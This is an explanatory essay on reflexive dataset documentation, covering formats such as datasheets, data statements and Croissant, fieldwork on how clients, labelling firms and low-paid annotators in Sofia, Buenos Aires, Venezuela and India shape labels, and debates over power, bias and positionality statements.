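# Reflexive dataset documentation: recording who holds power over a dataset and whose values it carries

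## What does a dataset's record usually say, and what does it leave out?

In reflexive dataset documentation, the people who made a machine-learning dataset record how it came about and examine together how their positions and working relations shaped the data. A machine-learning dataset is a collection of examples, such as photographs or sentences, that a program learns a task from or that developers test it on. In many datasets, each example has a label, a short note of what it shows or how a person judged it. The dataset record is the written documentation that accompanies the examples and any labels. Researchers have proposed dozens of formats for such records. From a good one, a stranger can learn what the data contain, how someone collected them and what uses they suit, but it is much harder to learn who chose the categories or whether anyone involved later could have objected.

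### From a product idea to a labelled photograph

*Documenting Computer Vision Datasets* (Miceli, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes how a Western European company that makes identification and verification systems ordered pictures of faces. The company was the requester, which is the company or research group that orders data or labels and pays for them. It set the terms of the dataset to suit a product it had in mind. It wanted diverse faces, and it defined diversity as five ethnicities: Caucasian, African, Middle Eastern, Latin American and Asian. A list like this, together with the rules for applying it, is a label scheme.

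The job went to a labelling firm, a company that employs or contracts people to collect and label data for requesters. The firm is in Sofia, Bulgaria, and works with refugees from the Middle East. When the researchers visited in July 2019, it had three salaried employees and about 60 contractors, whom it paid by the picture or the annotation. Project managers take the requester's written instructions and brief the data workers, who are paid to collect, label or check data. Data workers who assign labels are called annotators.

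Suppose a photograph shows a woman with a Lebanese father and a Brazilian mother. The classification system's categories are mutually exclusive, so an annotator has to label her either Middle Eastern or Latin American. Annotators in doubt often trust their manager's judgement, according to Miceli and colleagues, and the firm's own rule is to do what the client ordered. The photograph becomes one row in a file, an image with one of five labels beside it, and the client trains its model on many such rows. The row doesn't record any hesitation over the label, and the woman had no say in it.

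The woman is invented, but the founder of the Sofia firm did tell the interviewers that it was "very debatable" whether these five categories could classify people around the world. Miceli and colleagues report that the parties do not negotiate such points.

It is uncertain how typical this is. The study draws on several weeks of observation at the Sofia firm and a larger one in Buenos Aires, plus thirty interviews with data workers, managers and computer-vision practitioners, and it warns against generalising to all production of image data. Many datasets have a shorter chain. A university group may write the label scheme, label the examples and publish the result, so that the same people act as requester, firm and annotator.

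### The formats of 2018 to 2022

In 2018 machine learning had no standard form for documenting datasets. Timnit Gebru and colleagues borrowed one from electronics, where even a simple component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) proposes a list of questions for a dataset's creators to read before they collect any data and answer as they work. The 2021 version has 57 numbered questions, seven of which are "Any other comments?". The questions follow the life of a dataset, from motivation, composition and collection through preprocessing and labelling to uses, distribution and maintenance. Creators who answer every question state who funded the dataset, whether the examples are a sample from a larger set, how much the crowdworkers were paid, whether the people in the data consented, and for which tasks nobody should use the dataset.

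Gebru and colleagues wanted dataset creators to write the answers themselves rather than have software fill them in, because they hoped that creators would reflect while writing and change their plans as a result. They also said that a datasheet does not prove what is in a dataset or demonstrate construct validity. In the Sofia case, construct validity would mean that the five labels measure ethnicity. A datasheet for the face photographs could be complete and accurate and still not establish whether "Latin American" refers to anything visible in a photograph.

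Emily Bender and Batya Friedman designed data statements, also in 2018, for language data. In a data statement, a dataset's creators describe the variety of language it contains and the demographics of its speakers, as *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) summarises the format. Bender and Friedman wanted a statement to accompany every new dataset and every language system built from one. According to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021), the statements for a system's training, tuning and test data would together form a chronology of its development.

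*The Dataset Nutrition Label* (2018) proposes a label modeled on the panel on food packaging. Some of its modules are in plain language, while software computes others, such as the distribution of each variable and how variables vary together. The label is meant to let an analyst look a dataset over quickly before building a model on it. Pushkarna and colleagues proposed data cards in 2022. These summarize, for a mixed readership, the things that shaped the data but cannot be inferred from the data alone. They include explanations and rationales as well as facts.

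Documenting a dataset takes work. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* includes datasheets and nutrition labels for three heavily used datasets (Adult, German Credit and COMPAS), but uses a shorter format of its own for the rest of the survey because doing the same for every dataset was judged too demanding.

### What is in use in 2025 and 2026

Some datasets still use the older documentation formats. *ProactBench* (2026), a benchmark of 198 dialogues, includes a datasheet that follows Gebru's format. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026), an audit, found full data statements for several of the datasets it covered, but also found a weakness in how people write them. One exemplary statement, for the XTREMESPEECH collection, answers each question once for four countries and four languages, and gives no sign that the Kenyan part of the collection had a reliability score (kappa)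 of 0.13, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Documentation practice is uneven, though. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) noted that no industry standard had formed. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) describes datasheets as popular, with more than 2,000 citations, but also cites studies that found machine-learning documentation inconsistent and incomplete. In *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, Appel (2025) similarly concluded from a literature review that practitioners do not regularly adopt existing standards.

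Many datasets are now described in Croissant, a structured file format that software can parse. Industry and academic researchers developed it together and presented it in *Croissant* (2024). It builds on Schema.org, a shared vocabulary for describing things on the web. *Croissant Baker* (Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues, 2026) lists the format's parts: general facts such as name, licence and creators; an inventory of files; the structure of the records, with the type of each field; and machine-learning details such as which examples are for training and which for testing. The format does not change the data, as *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) points out, and it lets common machine-learning frameworks load them directly. *Croissant Baker* reports that hundreds of thousands of datasets across Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and Google Dataset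 Search use it, and NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, now requires Croissant files for new datasets.

Croissant's "Responsible AI" extension adds fields for matters that datasheets cover in prose, such as collection, annotation and bias. A dataset can have both. In *ProactBench*, the Croissant file is the official entry point to the data, and the datasheet repeats the file's Responsible AI content for reviewers who prefer a narrative.

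Documentation has also become more automated. *From Reflection to Repair* (Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres and colleagues, 2026) reviews 59 publications that together propose 51 documentation tools. Of these, 25 have a person write the record by hand, 17 turn a person's text into documentation, and nine work almost entirely from machine-readable information. The last two groups have become more common in recent years. For example, the tool that Al Attrach and colleagues built derives a dataset's structure from its files and leaves descriptions and other context to people, or to AI agents under human review. That seems a sensible division of labour, but it doesn't solve the problem of the five ethnicities. A program can establish from the files that a column holds one of five words, but not who chose those words.

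### Seventeen things a record could cover

Miceli and colleagues listed seventeen dimensions of a dataset that documentation might describe, and marked which ones appear in each of six earlier works. Three of these works introduced datasheets, data statements and the Nutrition Label. In two others, Seck and colleagues and Choi and colleagues applied datasheets to their own datasets. In the sixth, Geiger and colleagues studied how academic papers report human labelling.

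| Dimensions | Works covering each, out of six |
|---|---|
| Actors involved; composition; collection process; processing steps; distribution | 5 |
| Motivation; intended uses; maintenance; potential impacts and ethical issues; team composition and diversity | 4 |
| Software and other tools; payment of workers | 3 |
| Training of data workers; definitions and instructions for annotation | 2 |
| Production settings and hierarchies; procedures for resolving discrepancies; rationale for the framing of the collection and for the label scheme | 1 |

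The counts are rough. Three of the six works are datasheets, so the six are not fully independent, and the authors acknowledge that the dimensions overlap. A tick also doesn't show how thoroughly a work covers a dimension. "Actors involved" scores five, but a record can list the funder and the annotators and still omit which of them could overrule the other. The comparison predates data cards, which do have room for rationales.

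It also predates Croissant, which still has the gap. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 fields for version 1.1, 20 of them in the Responsible AI part. They include the annotation method and platform, the number of labels per item and the demographics of the annotators. There is no field for who chose the label scheme or why, and none for pay. A conscientious author could put both under annotation method, but nothing on the form prompts it.

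People mostly write what the form has a field for. In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, first published in 2023, Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025) checked the download pages of 100 popular datasets on four repositories. Some kinds of information were on almost every page in repositories whose forms include them, and on almost no pages in the others. Creators were named on 86 pages and a funder on six. Information about the people who cleaned or labelled the data appeared on 44 per cent of Hugging Face pages, helped by tags in the site's template, and on no pages in the other three repositories.

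Papers about datasets tend to be fuller than download pages, but they leave out similar information. Arda and colleagues had people check what 102 papers report, many of them about Hugging Face's most downloaded datasets. All the papers described how the data were collected, and 93 per cent described the annotation method. Only 43 per cent gave any annotator demographics, and 34 per cent named the platform where the annotation took place. Some of these omissions are reasonable, since software did part or all of the labelling in many of the datasets. The checkers also had trouble with a field as simple as "publisher". Some took it to mean the site hosting the data, others the paper's venue or the authors' employer, and their agreement was slightly below chance.

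### Two questions, answered in full

Miceli and colleagues use two datasheet questions to make their case against existing datasheets. One is "who created this dataset?" In the 2021 version, the creators also state on whose behalf they worked, so datasheets record more than the short form suggests. For the Sofia order, a full answer would be that a Bulgarian labelling firm produced the dataset for a Western European maker of identification systems. The answers on funding and compensation would add that the client paid and that contractors were paid per picture.

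That would be a better record than most, but it names the parties without recording what each of them could decide. A reader could not tell from it that the client had fixed the five categories before the data workers began, that the head of the firm found those categories debatable, or whether a contractor who disagreed had anyone to tell.

The other question is whether the dataset identifies any subpopulations, for example by age or gender. If it does, the creators explain how they identified the groups and how the examples divide among them. Here they would list five ethnic groups, describe how the workers sorted the faces, and give a count for each group. They would not explain why they used these five groups or what happened to photographs that fitted two groups or none. Suppose each group makes up a fifth of the images. A developer who reads the record may well call the dataset balanced,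 but it is balanced only with respect to a list that one client drew up for one product. If "Asian" were split into South Asian and East Asian, the same images might be badly unbalanced.

Gebru and colleagues did not mean their datasheet questions to be exhaustive. They expected teams to adapt them, and every section ends with an invitation to add comments, where a team could record whatever the questions leave out. But somebody first has to notice that the five categories were a choice, and according to Miceli and colleagues, the people involved mostly take such decisions as self-evident and so don't record them.

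## What makes dataset documentation reflexive, and why does it deal with power?

A longer form would do little about decisions that seem self-evident to the people who make them, because they would fill in the extra fields with the same assumptions. Miceli and colleagues therefore proposed changing how people document datasets, with reflexivity at the centre. Reflexivity means examining how one's own position, discipline and working relations shape what one takes for granted. The idea comes from the social sciences, where researchers belong to the societies they study.

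### Bourdieu's three sources of bias

Miceli and colleagues took their idea of reflexivity from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who wanted sociologists to turn their methods on themselves. Bourdieu held that three things distort a researcher's view. The first is the researcher's place in society, including class, gender and ethnicity. The second is the discipline, whose traditions and rivalries make some questions seem natural and others odd. The third is "intellectualist bias", the scholar's belief that they are a detached observer of what they study.

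Some of these are harder to notice than others. Emirbayer and Desmond (2011), in *Race and reflexivity*, explain that Bourdieu called social position "the most superficial" of the three, because critics with other prejudices will usually point it out. Colleagues have less reason to point out a discipline's habits, because they share them. Detachment is the hardest to notice, since scholars in every discipline have the leisure to step back from the world and think about it.

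Miceli and colleagues discuss what each of the three sources of bias would mean for data work in general. The order for faces of five ethnicities is a good case to try them on, though they don't apply the three to it one by one.

Social position matters a great deal in that order. The contractors in Sofia were refugees on piece rates, most of them without technical education, and their client was in a richer part of Europe. Some contractors presumably had views on who counts as Middle Eastern, but they weren't paid for time spent arguing over a category. Miceli and colleagues want documentation to consider workers in relation to the other parties, so it would need to record not only that the annotators were refugees, but also that some of the people with the most reason to doubt the list had the least say over it.

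Habits in computer vision explain other features of the order, such as its mutually exclusive categories. Miceli and colleagues add that image datasets generally present race and gender as indisputable, and that people in the field assume a fixed link between how someone looks and what they are. Emirbayer and Desmond criticise social scientists who have a similar habit of treating racial groups as internally uniform and sharply separated from one another. A team that examined this habit might ask whether the product needed ethnic labels at all, since the client wanted varied faces and there may be ways to collect them without sorting people into five groups.

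Detachment shows in the phrases "raw data" and "ground truth". Ground truth is the set of labels that developers treat as correct when they train or test a model. An engineer who opens the finished file can easily think of "Asian" as a recorded fact about a face. A reflexive account would describe it as a contractor's choice from a client's list, perhaps made after asking a manager. Bourdieu's idea applies less well here than the other two because he was writing about people with time to contemplate, and a contractor on piece rates has very little. His criticism applies mainly to engineers and researchers who commission labels and then forget that they did.

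Looking only at social position would also be a mistake. Emirbayer and Desmond recount Bourdieu's warning against a "short-circuit fallacy", in which a critic explains a piece of work directly from the author's place in society without considering the discipline the author works in. In data work, the equivalent would be explaining a label by the annotator's nationality. The client's instructions and the manager's rulings limit how much an annotator's beliefs about ethnicity affect the labels.

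### A document, and the work of writing it

Miceli and colleagues use "documentation" in two senses. The first is an artefact, the finished document, which they imagine passing between client, labelling firm and workers so that each can read and respond to it. The second is a practice, the activity of documenting, in which people bring their routines and preconceptions into the open. A manager could write a very full document alone, a month after delivery, without anyone reflecting on these. Miceli and colleagues concede that documentation is neither necessary nor sufficient for reflection. They warn that if regulators demand only the document, companies may treat it as paperwork.

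They also insist that the examination be collective, following Bourdieu, who was less interested in researchers' private psychology than in the assumptions built into their tools. Susen (2016), in *The Sociological Challenge of Reflexivity in Bourdieusian Thought*, describes Bourdieu's reflexivity as a shared enterprise rather than a burden for the lone academic. A review in Books & Ideas cautions that solitary self-analysis can quickly become self-indulgent.

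A more practical reason in data work is that nobody involved in the Sofia order could see all of it. The client knew why it wanted five groups, though it may never have written the reason down. A project manager would know which photographs caused doubt, and the contractors would know what they did with them when nobody was available to ask. Each could write an honest account and still miss what the others knew. Comparing accounts might show the client that its categories had been hard to apply and help the workers understand what the categories were for.

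It is unclear whether they would speak frankly, since one side pays the other. Miceli and colleagues hope that reflexive documentation would "ideally" encourage people in vulnerable positions to raise questions, but they had not tried it. Their fieldwork describes existing practice, including obstacles such as lack of time. They left it to future research to fit the proposal into real production and design guidelines with practitioners. Alejandro, in *The Future of Reflexivity in Practice*, finds that social scientists also have limited guidance on how to carry out reflexivity, and wants to turn it into methods that people can teach and learn.

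### The "who questions"

Miceli and colleagues also draw on feminist writing about knowledge. Standpoint theory, which they trace to Dorothy Smith, Patricia Hill Collins and Sandra Harding, holds that what people know depends partly on their position in society. Collins also coined the term "matrix of domination" for how systems of power, such as those of race, class and gender, are arranged and experienced. In *Data Feminism* (2020), Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein define reflexivity as the ability to reflect on one's position within that matrix and to take responsibility for it.

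The responsibility goes beyond Bourdieu's scheme, which is mostly about seeing more clearly. D'Ignazio and Klein also offer a tool that is easier to use in a meeting. They compare making "raw" data to cooking and recommend asking "who questions" about how it was done. For the face order, a team could ask who wanted the pictures, who drew up the five groups, who had to apply them and who would be harmed if the finished system failed to recognise somebody. These questions immediately draw attention to the people in the photographs, whereas Bourdieu's three sources of bias all concern the observers.

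More recent work extends the same ideas. In *QUINTA*, Boyd (2025) sets out a framework in which researchers examine their own part in a project at six stages: task design, data collection, cleaning, exploration, modelling and interpretation. Boyd applies it to data from the #metoo movement. Tarana Burke, a Black woman, had used the phrase "me too" for ten years before the hashtag spread, but the viral movement centred largely on white women. An analyst who collects only the popular hashtag can unintentionally repeat that displacement. Boyd's framework focuses on the researcher, while Miceli and colleagues spread the examination along a chain of companies. In *Label from Somewhere* (2026), annotators receive prompts to reflect on their own positions.

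### Transparency, bias audits and positionality statements

Reflexive documentation overlaps with several more familiar practices, of which transparency is the closest. Boyd considers transparency key to reflexivity but points out that one does not entail the other. The face client could publish its label scheme, instructions and rates of pay without ever asking why there were five groups. A client and a supplier could also be reflexive without being transparent, if they examined the order thoroughly but kept the results confidential.

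A bias audit measures a dataset or a model against some standard. *Studying Up Machine Learning Data* (Miceli, Posada and Yang, 2021) discusses a famous audit in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested gender classifiers from Microsoft, Face++ and IBM. Darker-skinned women were up to 44 times as likely as lighter-skinned men to be misclassified. Self-examination at those companies would not have produced that number. An audit of the face dataset could similarly count the images in each group and compare a model's error rates across groups. But it would start from a set of groups, and auditors who used the client's five would have no particular reason to question them.

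In a positionality statement, authors describe the parts of their social and professional background that bear on their work. Boyd, for example, mentions being a person of colour, training primarily as a computer scientist and working in the United States. The face client might disclose in such a statement that its engineers were all Western Europeans. That could help a reader guess why the list looks as it does, but it would mostly cover what Bourdieu thought was the most superficial source of bias. The reader still would not know whether the Sofia firm could have refused a category.

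### Why "power" and not "bias"?

Reflexive documentation could be about anything people take for granted, but Miceli, Posada and Yang argue that it should be about power in particular. Their article, a commentary rather than a systematic review, opens with a case from 2015. Facebook required its users to go by their real names, and it cancelled the accounts of hundreds of Indigenous North Americans because its algorithm failed to recognise their names as real. They don't think it would be wrong to call this biased training data and add more Indigenous names, but they think doing so would skip the questions of what a real name is, who decides, and whether Facebook needed the policy.

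Their general argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers define data bias as a systematic distortion, which they can measure by comparing a dataset with reference samples from elsewhere.
2. A distortion has to be a distortion of something, so the definition assumes that data have a true value to depart from.
3. People produce data within unequal social relations, so there is no neutral true value.
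4. The value that a project treats as true is therefore one that somebody had the power to set.
5. Research that looks only for distortions leaves that person's decision unexamined.

The argument's weakest step is the move from distortion to absolute truth. A researcher can measure how far a dataset departs from a stated target without believing that the target is the truth about the world. Suppose the face dataset has 1,000 pictures, 200 for each of five ethnicities. Measured against equal shares, it has no distortion. Measured against a customer base that is 60 per cent Caucasian and 10 per cent each of the others, it is 40 percentage points short of Caucasian faces. Both calculations are correct, but they don't determine which comparison to use. A more modest version of the argument therefore still holds, in which bias can be measured, but only against a standard, and it matters who chose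 that standard.

Miceli, Posada and Yang then argue that much research on annotators assumes that data should match a ground truth, that workers are free enough to depart from it by following their own judgement, and that doing so harms the data. They cite a 2019 paper by Hube and colleagues, who found that crowdworkers with extreme opinions can produce biased labels and designed a way to reduce the effect. Miceli, Posada and Yang object mainly to the assumption that workers are free. One crowdworker they interviewed, a retired woman in Venezuela, did data work to supplement a monthly pension worth about one US dollar. Platforms can ban workers who don't follow instructions, so someone in her situation is more likely to give the answer the client wants than to impose her own view.

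This seems right for tasks with detailed instructions, such as sorting faces into a fixed list of categories, but less obviously right for tasks that ask for an opinion. A crowdworker who rates whether a political comment is offensive may have few rights and still bring strong views to the rating. The interviews show how dependent some workers are, but they don't measure how much that dependence changes the labels.

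Thinking about power mostly changes where people look for a problem and what they might do about it. If the face dataset is biased, the remedy is to collect more pictures of some group or to correct the annotators. If the problem is that one company can set the categories for everyone else, the remedies include letting the supplier contest the list, asking the people in the photographs how they describe themselves, or dropping the labels. Miceli, Posada and Yang borrow the phrase "studying up" from the anthropologist Laura Nader, who urged colleagues to study elites as well as the poor. In data work, that means studying requesters, who often appear in the literature as mere consumers of data even when they wrote every instruction.

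It also leaves room to ask whether anyone should build the system. A face recognition system that works equally well on everyone may be more dangerous when an oppressive government uses it than one that works badly. Miceli, Posada and Yang accept that debiasing sometimes reduces harm, and they want the two kinds of research to inform each other. That is sensible, because one of the best pieces of evidence in their own article is Buolamwini and Gebru's audit, which simply measured error rates.

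### Can anyone check a claim about power?

A sceptic could answer that bias can at least be measured, whereas claims about power can be hard to falsify. If annotators in Sofia object to the five categories, a researcher can cite that as evidence of the client's dominance, and if they don't object, the researcher can cite that as evidence of how thoroughly they have accepted it. Because the theory fits both outcomes, it doesn't predict much.

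This is a fair complaint about the general claim that power shapes data, but a dataset record can make much narrower claims. One might be "The client fixed the five categories before collection began, and the supplier could not change them." An email in which the client agreed to add a sixth category would refute it. One could also test whether the threat of lost pay affects the labels, by giving two groups of annotators the same photographs and categories and telling only one group that they may reject a category without losing pay. If both groups produce the same labels and reject nothing, the threat probably made little difference to that task.

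Neither the fieldwork in Sofia and Buenos Aires nor the commentary includes such a test. Miceli, Posada and Yang would probably consider it insufficient, since they hold that researchers can't understand data work through quantitative measures alone and need to observe and interview people. Observation is the better way to learn why nobody objected. But without some comparison, it is hard to tell whether an unequal relationship changed the data or was unfair to the workers but left the data much the same. Both kinds of relationship belong in the record, for different reasons.

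### Does reflexivity lead to better knowledge?

In *Against Reflexivity as an Academic Virtue and Source of Privileged Knowledge* (2000), the sociologist Michael Lynch argued that reflexivity is an ordinary feature of what people do, and that professing it does not make an academic's analysis more insightful. Applied to datasets, the objection would be that a team can examine itself sincerely, keep the same wrong categories, and become more confident in them.

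Emirbayer and Desmond, who defend reflexivity, agree with part of this. They reject the view that belonging to a group gives someone access to truths outsiders can't reach. White scholars who believed it might leave the study of race to others, and nonwhite scholars might excuse themselves from examining their own assumptions. So a refugee contractor's opinion of the category "Middle Eastern" is not correct just because the contractor comes from Syria, and the founder's remark that the five categories were "very debatable" is not automatically correct either. Both are good reasons to check the categories, which the team could do by asking people in the photographs which group they would choose and counting how many want two or none.

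On this reading, reflexivity helps people find assumptions, but they still need ordinary evidence to decide whether those assumptions hold. That is close to what Bourdieu intended. Susen stresses that Bourdieu wanted to keep objectivity and thought social scientists would get closer to it by studying the conditions of their own work. Susen also warns that constant self-surveillance can end in paralysis. A team has to stop examining itself at some point and release the dataset, and Bourdieu's scheme has no rule for deciding when.

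Boyd reports a related worry among quantitative researchers, who fear that making the researcher's self part of the method will harm reliability and validity. Defenders of reflexivity reply that quantitative work already contains personal judgements about what to measure and how, and that recording them doesn't weaken the results. This is a persuasive argument for recording those judgements, but it doesn't show that reflexive teams get more accurate results, which is an empirical question.

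### Confession without consequences

Even people who favour reflexivity worry that it turns into a performance. Emirbayer and Desmond complain that many scholars confuse it with ritual self-disclosure, which often does more to establish the author's legitimacy than to advance the research. Gani and Khan (2024), in *Positionality Statements as a Function of Coloniality*, argue that when white researchers publicly confess their privilege, they put themselves back at the centre, relieve their guilt and may reassert their authority over people of colour, especially women. They write about international relations and rely on personal experience and the accounts of other scholars of colour, so their evidence shows that statements can have these effects but doesn't establish how often they do. In psychology, *The Retreat to Positionality Statements* (2026) criticises the assumptions behind the practice.

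Wonkhe's *Positionality statements are relevant for all research* defends the statements and recommends them for quantitative work too, while admitting that they can become tokenistic. Gani and Khan exempt reflexivity that examines practices and institutions from their criticism, because it can lead to changes for which people are accountable. A blog post from the Global Development Institute gives an example of what might follow a confession. A researcher who felt that Western influences had overshadowed her role let an Indigenous community member take her place at a conference.

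This criticism applies less to Miceli and colleagues, because they ask about relations between organisations as well as the writer's identity. But their proposal can still be abused in the same way. The face client could frankly admit in the dataset's documentation that it imposed five categories on a small supplier, then send the supplier the same list with its next order. Workers may also have good reasons to keep quiet. Miceli, Posada and Yang expect even well-informed workers to hesitate to question accepted practices in a document their managers will read.

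## Who decides what is collected and how it is labelled?

In the Sofia order for five ethnicities, the client chose the categories and nobody contested them. Since 2019 researchers have observed work at a handful of labelling firms and platforms and mostly found the same arrangement. But they mostly studied places where an outsider would expect it, and several of the best-known papers draw on the same visits and interviews, so the papers are not all independent evidence.

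### Two explanations for a doubtful label

Two annotators might label the same photograph of a dented car door differently, one as severe damage and the other as slight. Researchers who run experiments on annotators' backgrounds and opinions look for the cause in the annotators. Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, asked instead who had decided what "severe" means. In their account, people above the annotators usually set the categories and decide doubtful cases, and the annotators apply those decisions.

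If labels mostly reflect the annotators' outlook, a new team labelling the same photographs would produce a noticeably different dataset. If they mostly reflect the client's instructions, a new team would change little, but a new client could change a great deal.

The evidence comes from the 2019 visits to the Buenos Aires and Sofia firms and from 24 interviews. The interviews took place at those two firms, three larger labelling firms and a computer-vision company in Berlin. In one job at the Sofia firm, a Spanish client wanted workers to outline the damage in photographs of cars and classify it by type and severity. The client wrote the instructions and supplied the software. When annotators visibly disagreed, the firm called them in to align their understanding. Ali, who managed the job, didn't know what the data were for and hadn't asked.

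Another job came from a local company that wanted data for face recognition on mobile phones. Annotators had to label each face by sex, one of four age bands and one of seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and Afroamerican. A different client asked the same firm for five ethnicities, one of which was Middle Eastern. The list of seven has no such category, so an annotator would presumably have to label a Syrian face Caucasian. Although almost all the firm's workers came from the Middle East, Ali found the job easy and said nobody had asked him about it.

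Those two orders used much the same pool of workers but came from different clients, and the categories changed with the client. That favours the second explanation, at least for the choice of categories. Nobody measured how consistently workers then applied them.

Annotators also passed doubts about single images up the hierarchy. Elisabeth, a reviewer in Buenos Aires, said that annotators usually ask the reviewer, who asks the team leader, who asks the quality department, which asks the client. Miceli and colleagues found that this was more common than annotators settling a question among themselves. They explain it with Bourdieu's idea of symbolic power, the authority to impose a meaning that other people accept as natural. Elisabeth once felt sure of an interpretation until the client rejected it, and concluded, "I had been wrong all along." Deferring to the client may be reasonable when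 annotators rate the damage to a car door, because the client needs some standard for "severe" and is entitled to choose it, but being the client gives no similar claim to know a stranger's ethnicity.

The study has serious limits. Both firms deliberately hire people from poor or vulnerable groups, and the researchers chose such firms partly because they expected clear hierarchies and sharper tensions there. In Sofia, they interviewed people the founder had proposed, and they held the interviews in English, which several of those people spoke poorly. A worker who called the labels easy may have had no doubts, or may have had doubts that were hard to put into words.

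### American categories for Venezuelan workers

For *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) read 210 instruction documents from the Buenos Aires firm and from three platforms then popular in Venezuela, which they call Clickrating, Tasksource and Workerhub. These websites give small tasks to people at home and leave most of the supervision to software. The researchers also interviewed 41 data workers, six managers and eight people from companies that order data, and did some of the tasks themselves.

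The philosopher Michel Foucault used the word "dispositif" for a network of statements, actions and objects that together make one way of doing things seem normal. In data work, the network includes the written instructions, the worker's fear of losing an account and the menu of permitted labels. Each part supports the others. On these platforms, an annotator who disagreed with an instruction could not simply ignore it, because the menu was fixed and software checked the answers.

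Many instructions reflected American assumptions. In one task, workers had to choose only one label for each face: White, African American, Latinx or Hispanic, Asian, Indian or Ambiguous, although a Venezuelan can easily be both white and Hispanic. In other instructions, "foreign language" meant any language except English, and the examples of a "mail truck" were all US Postal Service vehicles. A worker on Tasksource kept mislabelling parts of the bathroom because the categories didn't match what she would call a shower at home. Gonzalo, who labelled hate speech on Workerhub, said that the requester would not count "kick the latinos out" as hateful.

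Commercial aims also shaped the definitions. A social media company asked workers whether posts were "building awareness", meaning awareness of a brand or product. Several tasks defined hate speech by the groups that US law protects, which leaves out people who face discrimination over caste or class. Miceli and Posada suggest that requesters were trying to reduce their legal risk, which is plausible but inferred from the documents.

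The company that requests the labels may also be following someone else's requirements. An engineer at a German computer-vision company told the researchers, "Noise is what doesn't fit your guidelines", and explained that his company bases its guidelines on what its client wants. A record that names only the company that ordered the labels could omit whoever originally wanted them.

It is hard to say how common any of this is, because the documents came from workers, the firm and web searches, and Miceli and Posada give examples rather than counts. Their Buenos Aires material also includes the 2019 fieldwork behind the earlier paper, and the founder of the Sofia firm appears in both papers.

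### Workers who appear in their own datasets

Requesters also decided what to collect, and sometimes they asked workers to supply the data themselves. A large e-commerce company asked the Buenos Aires firm for images that would help software recognise fake identity documents. Workers photographed their own documents and those of relatives, then altered some of the pictures to make fakes. They signed consent forms, but some were uneasy about the request. A manager had to reassure them without revealing much about the client's plans, because the firm had signed a confidentiality agreement.

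Workerhub offered money for photographs of family members, including children, along with their age and gender. These tasks paid a few dollars each, while collecting information from websites paid a few cents. Miceli and Posada report that workers' financial need outweighed any concern about privacy. A datasheet for the photographs or the identity documents could truthfully state that the workers agreed. For the identity documents, the reader would also need to know that the request came through the workers' employer, which could not fully explain it.

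### Why few people object

The Venezuelan workers earned between 15 and 60 US dollars a week, about 20 on average. They put the national minimum wage at the time at around one dollar a month. The platforms paid out only once a worker had earned between 5 and 12 dollars, and workers who lost their accounts before reaching that minimum lost the money. Instructions often warned that poor answers would lead to a ban. Olivia, who has diabetes and pays for her own insulin, told the researchers that she couldn't risk the job because it was her only income.

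Software on the platforms judged accuracy in three ways. It showed workers the same item twice to check for consistency, compared some answers with existing labels, and compared workers with one another, treating the most common answer as correct. The last check especially disadvantages workers who notice something others miss. If nine workers pass a post as harmless and a tenth recognises a local slur, the software counts the tenth as mistaken. Asking for an explanation could also be risky. Juan, whom Workerhub banned despite what he described as high accuracy, said that asking anything in its official chat could lead to a ban.

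Posada (2026), in *Data Work and Platform Extractivism*, an excerpt from the October 2026 book *Platform Extractivism*, follows one Venezuelan family in this economy. The 13-year-old son was the first to open an account on the platform Hive, and he eventually earned 18 cents by labelling street scenes. His parents and sister joined in, and on their best day, in December 2020, the family made 20 dollars. Early the next year, without any consultation with the family, the platform cut its rates and the best-paid task disappeared. Their weekly earnings then fell below the five-dollar minimum for a payout. Posada places such platforms in a longer history of foreign companies taking labour and resources from Latin America. The case also matters for documentation because a requester that tried to report its annotators' ages might not know that some were children.

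The book draws on web traffic, annotation instructions and 38 interviews with data workers. Posada told Hendrix (2026), in *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*, that the pandemic forced the fieldwork online in 2020 and 2021. The Venezuelan research in the 2022 paper dates from the same years, so the book is better read as a fuller account of that period than as a second test.

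Other surveys support the point about dependence but also show that Venezuela is an extreme case. *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that platform work was the main source of income for three quarters of the Venezuelan workers it covered. *Where does AI come from?* (2025) found that Venezuelans depended on platforms more than workers in any other Latin American country in its sample.

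### Fifty tasks an hour, or seventy

A requester can also influence labels by deciding how long each one may take. *Making Data Work Count* (Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) is a study of two labelling centres in the same company's network in India. One researcher spent 160 hours there over four visits in 2022, talked with 30 annotators as they worked, and recorded nine interviews with managers and senior team leads.

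Before a new job, a team would try out the task to see how many items it could finish in an hour, and the client then had to approve the target. On one mapping job the team arrived at 50, but the client expected 60 or 70. Going from 50 to 70 an hour cuts the time for each item from 72 seconds to 51, which leaves an annotator less time to zoom in, ask a neighbour or reconsider. The client therefore affects how carefully people can look, even if it never changes a category. Managers also pointed out that a short trial doesn't show how tired people become after weeks of the same work.

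Whenever a checker changed an answer, the centre recorded an error against the annotator who had given it. Managers then combined speed, accuracy and "goodwill" into a performance score from 1 to 4. Goodwill included how compliant annotators were, whether they helped colleagues and how often they asked for time off. Difficult items could lower an annotator's score. When an annotator called Teju couldn't tell whether a product was a film or a video game, a colleague advised her to skip it, because she would be lectured if her accuracy dropped.

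Skipping ambiguous items can make a dataset look better than it is. Suppose a team has 1,000 pairs of products to compare, of which 100 are ambiguous, and it answers 99 per cent of the clear pairs correctly but only half of the ambiguous ones. Its accuracy is about 94 per cent if it answers everything and 99 per cent if it skips the ambiguous pairs, but skipping them leaves the dataset without the examples that would most help a model trained on it. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues observed the advice to skip but did not measure how often people followed it.

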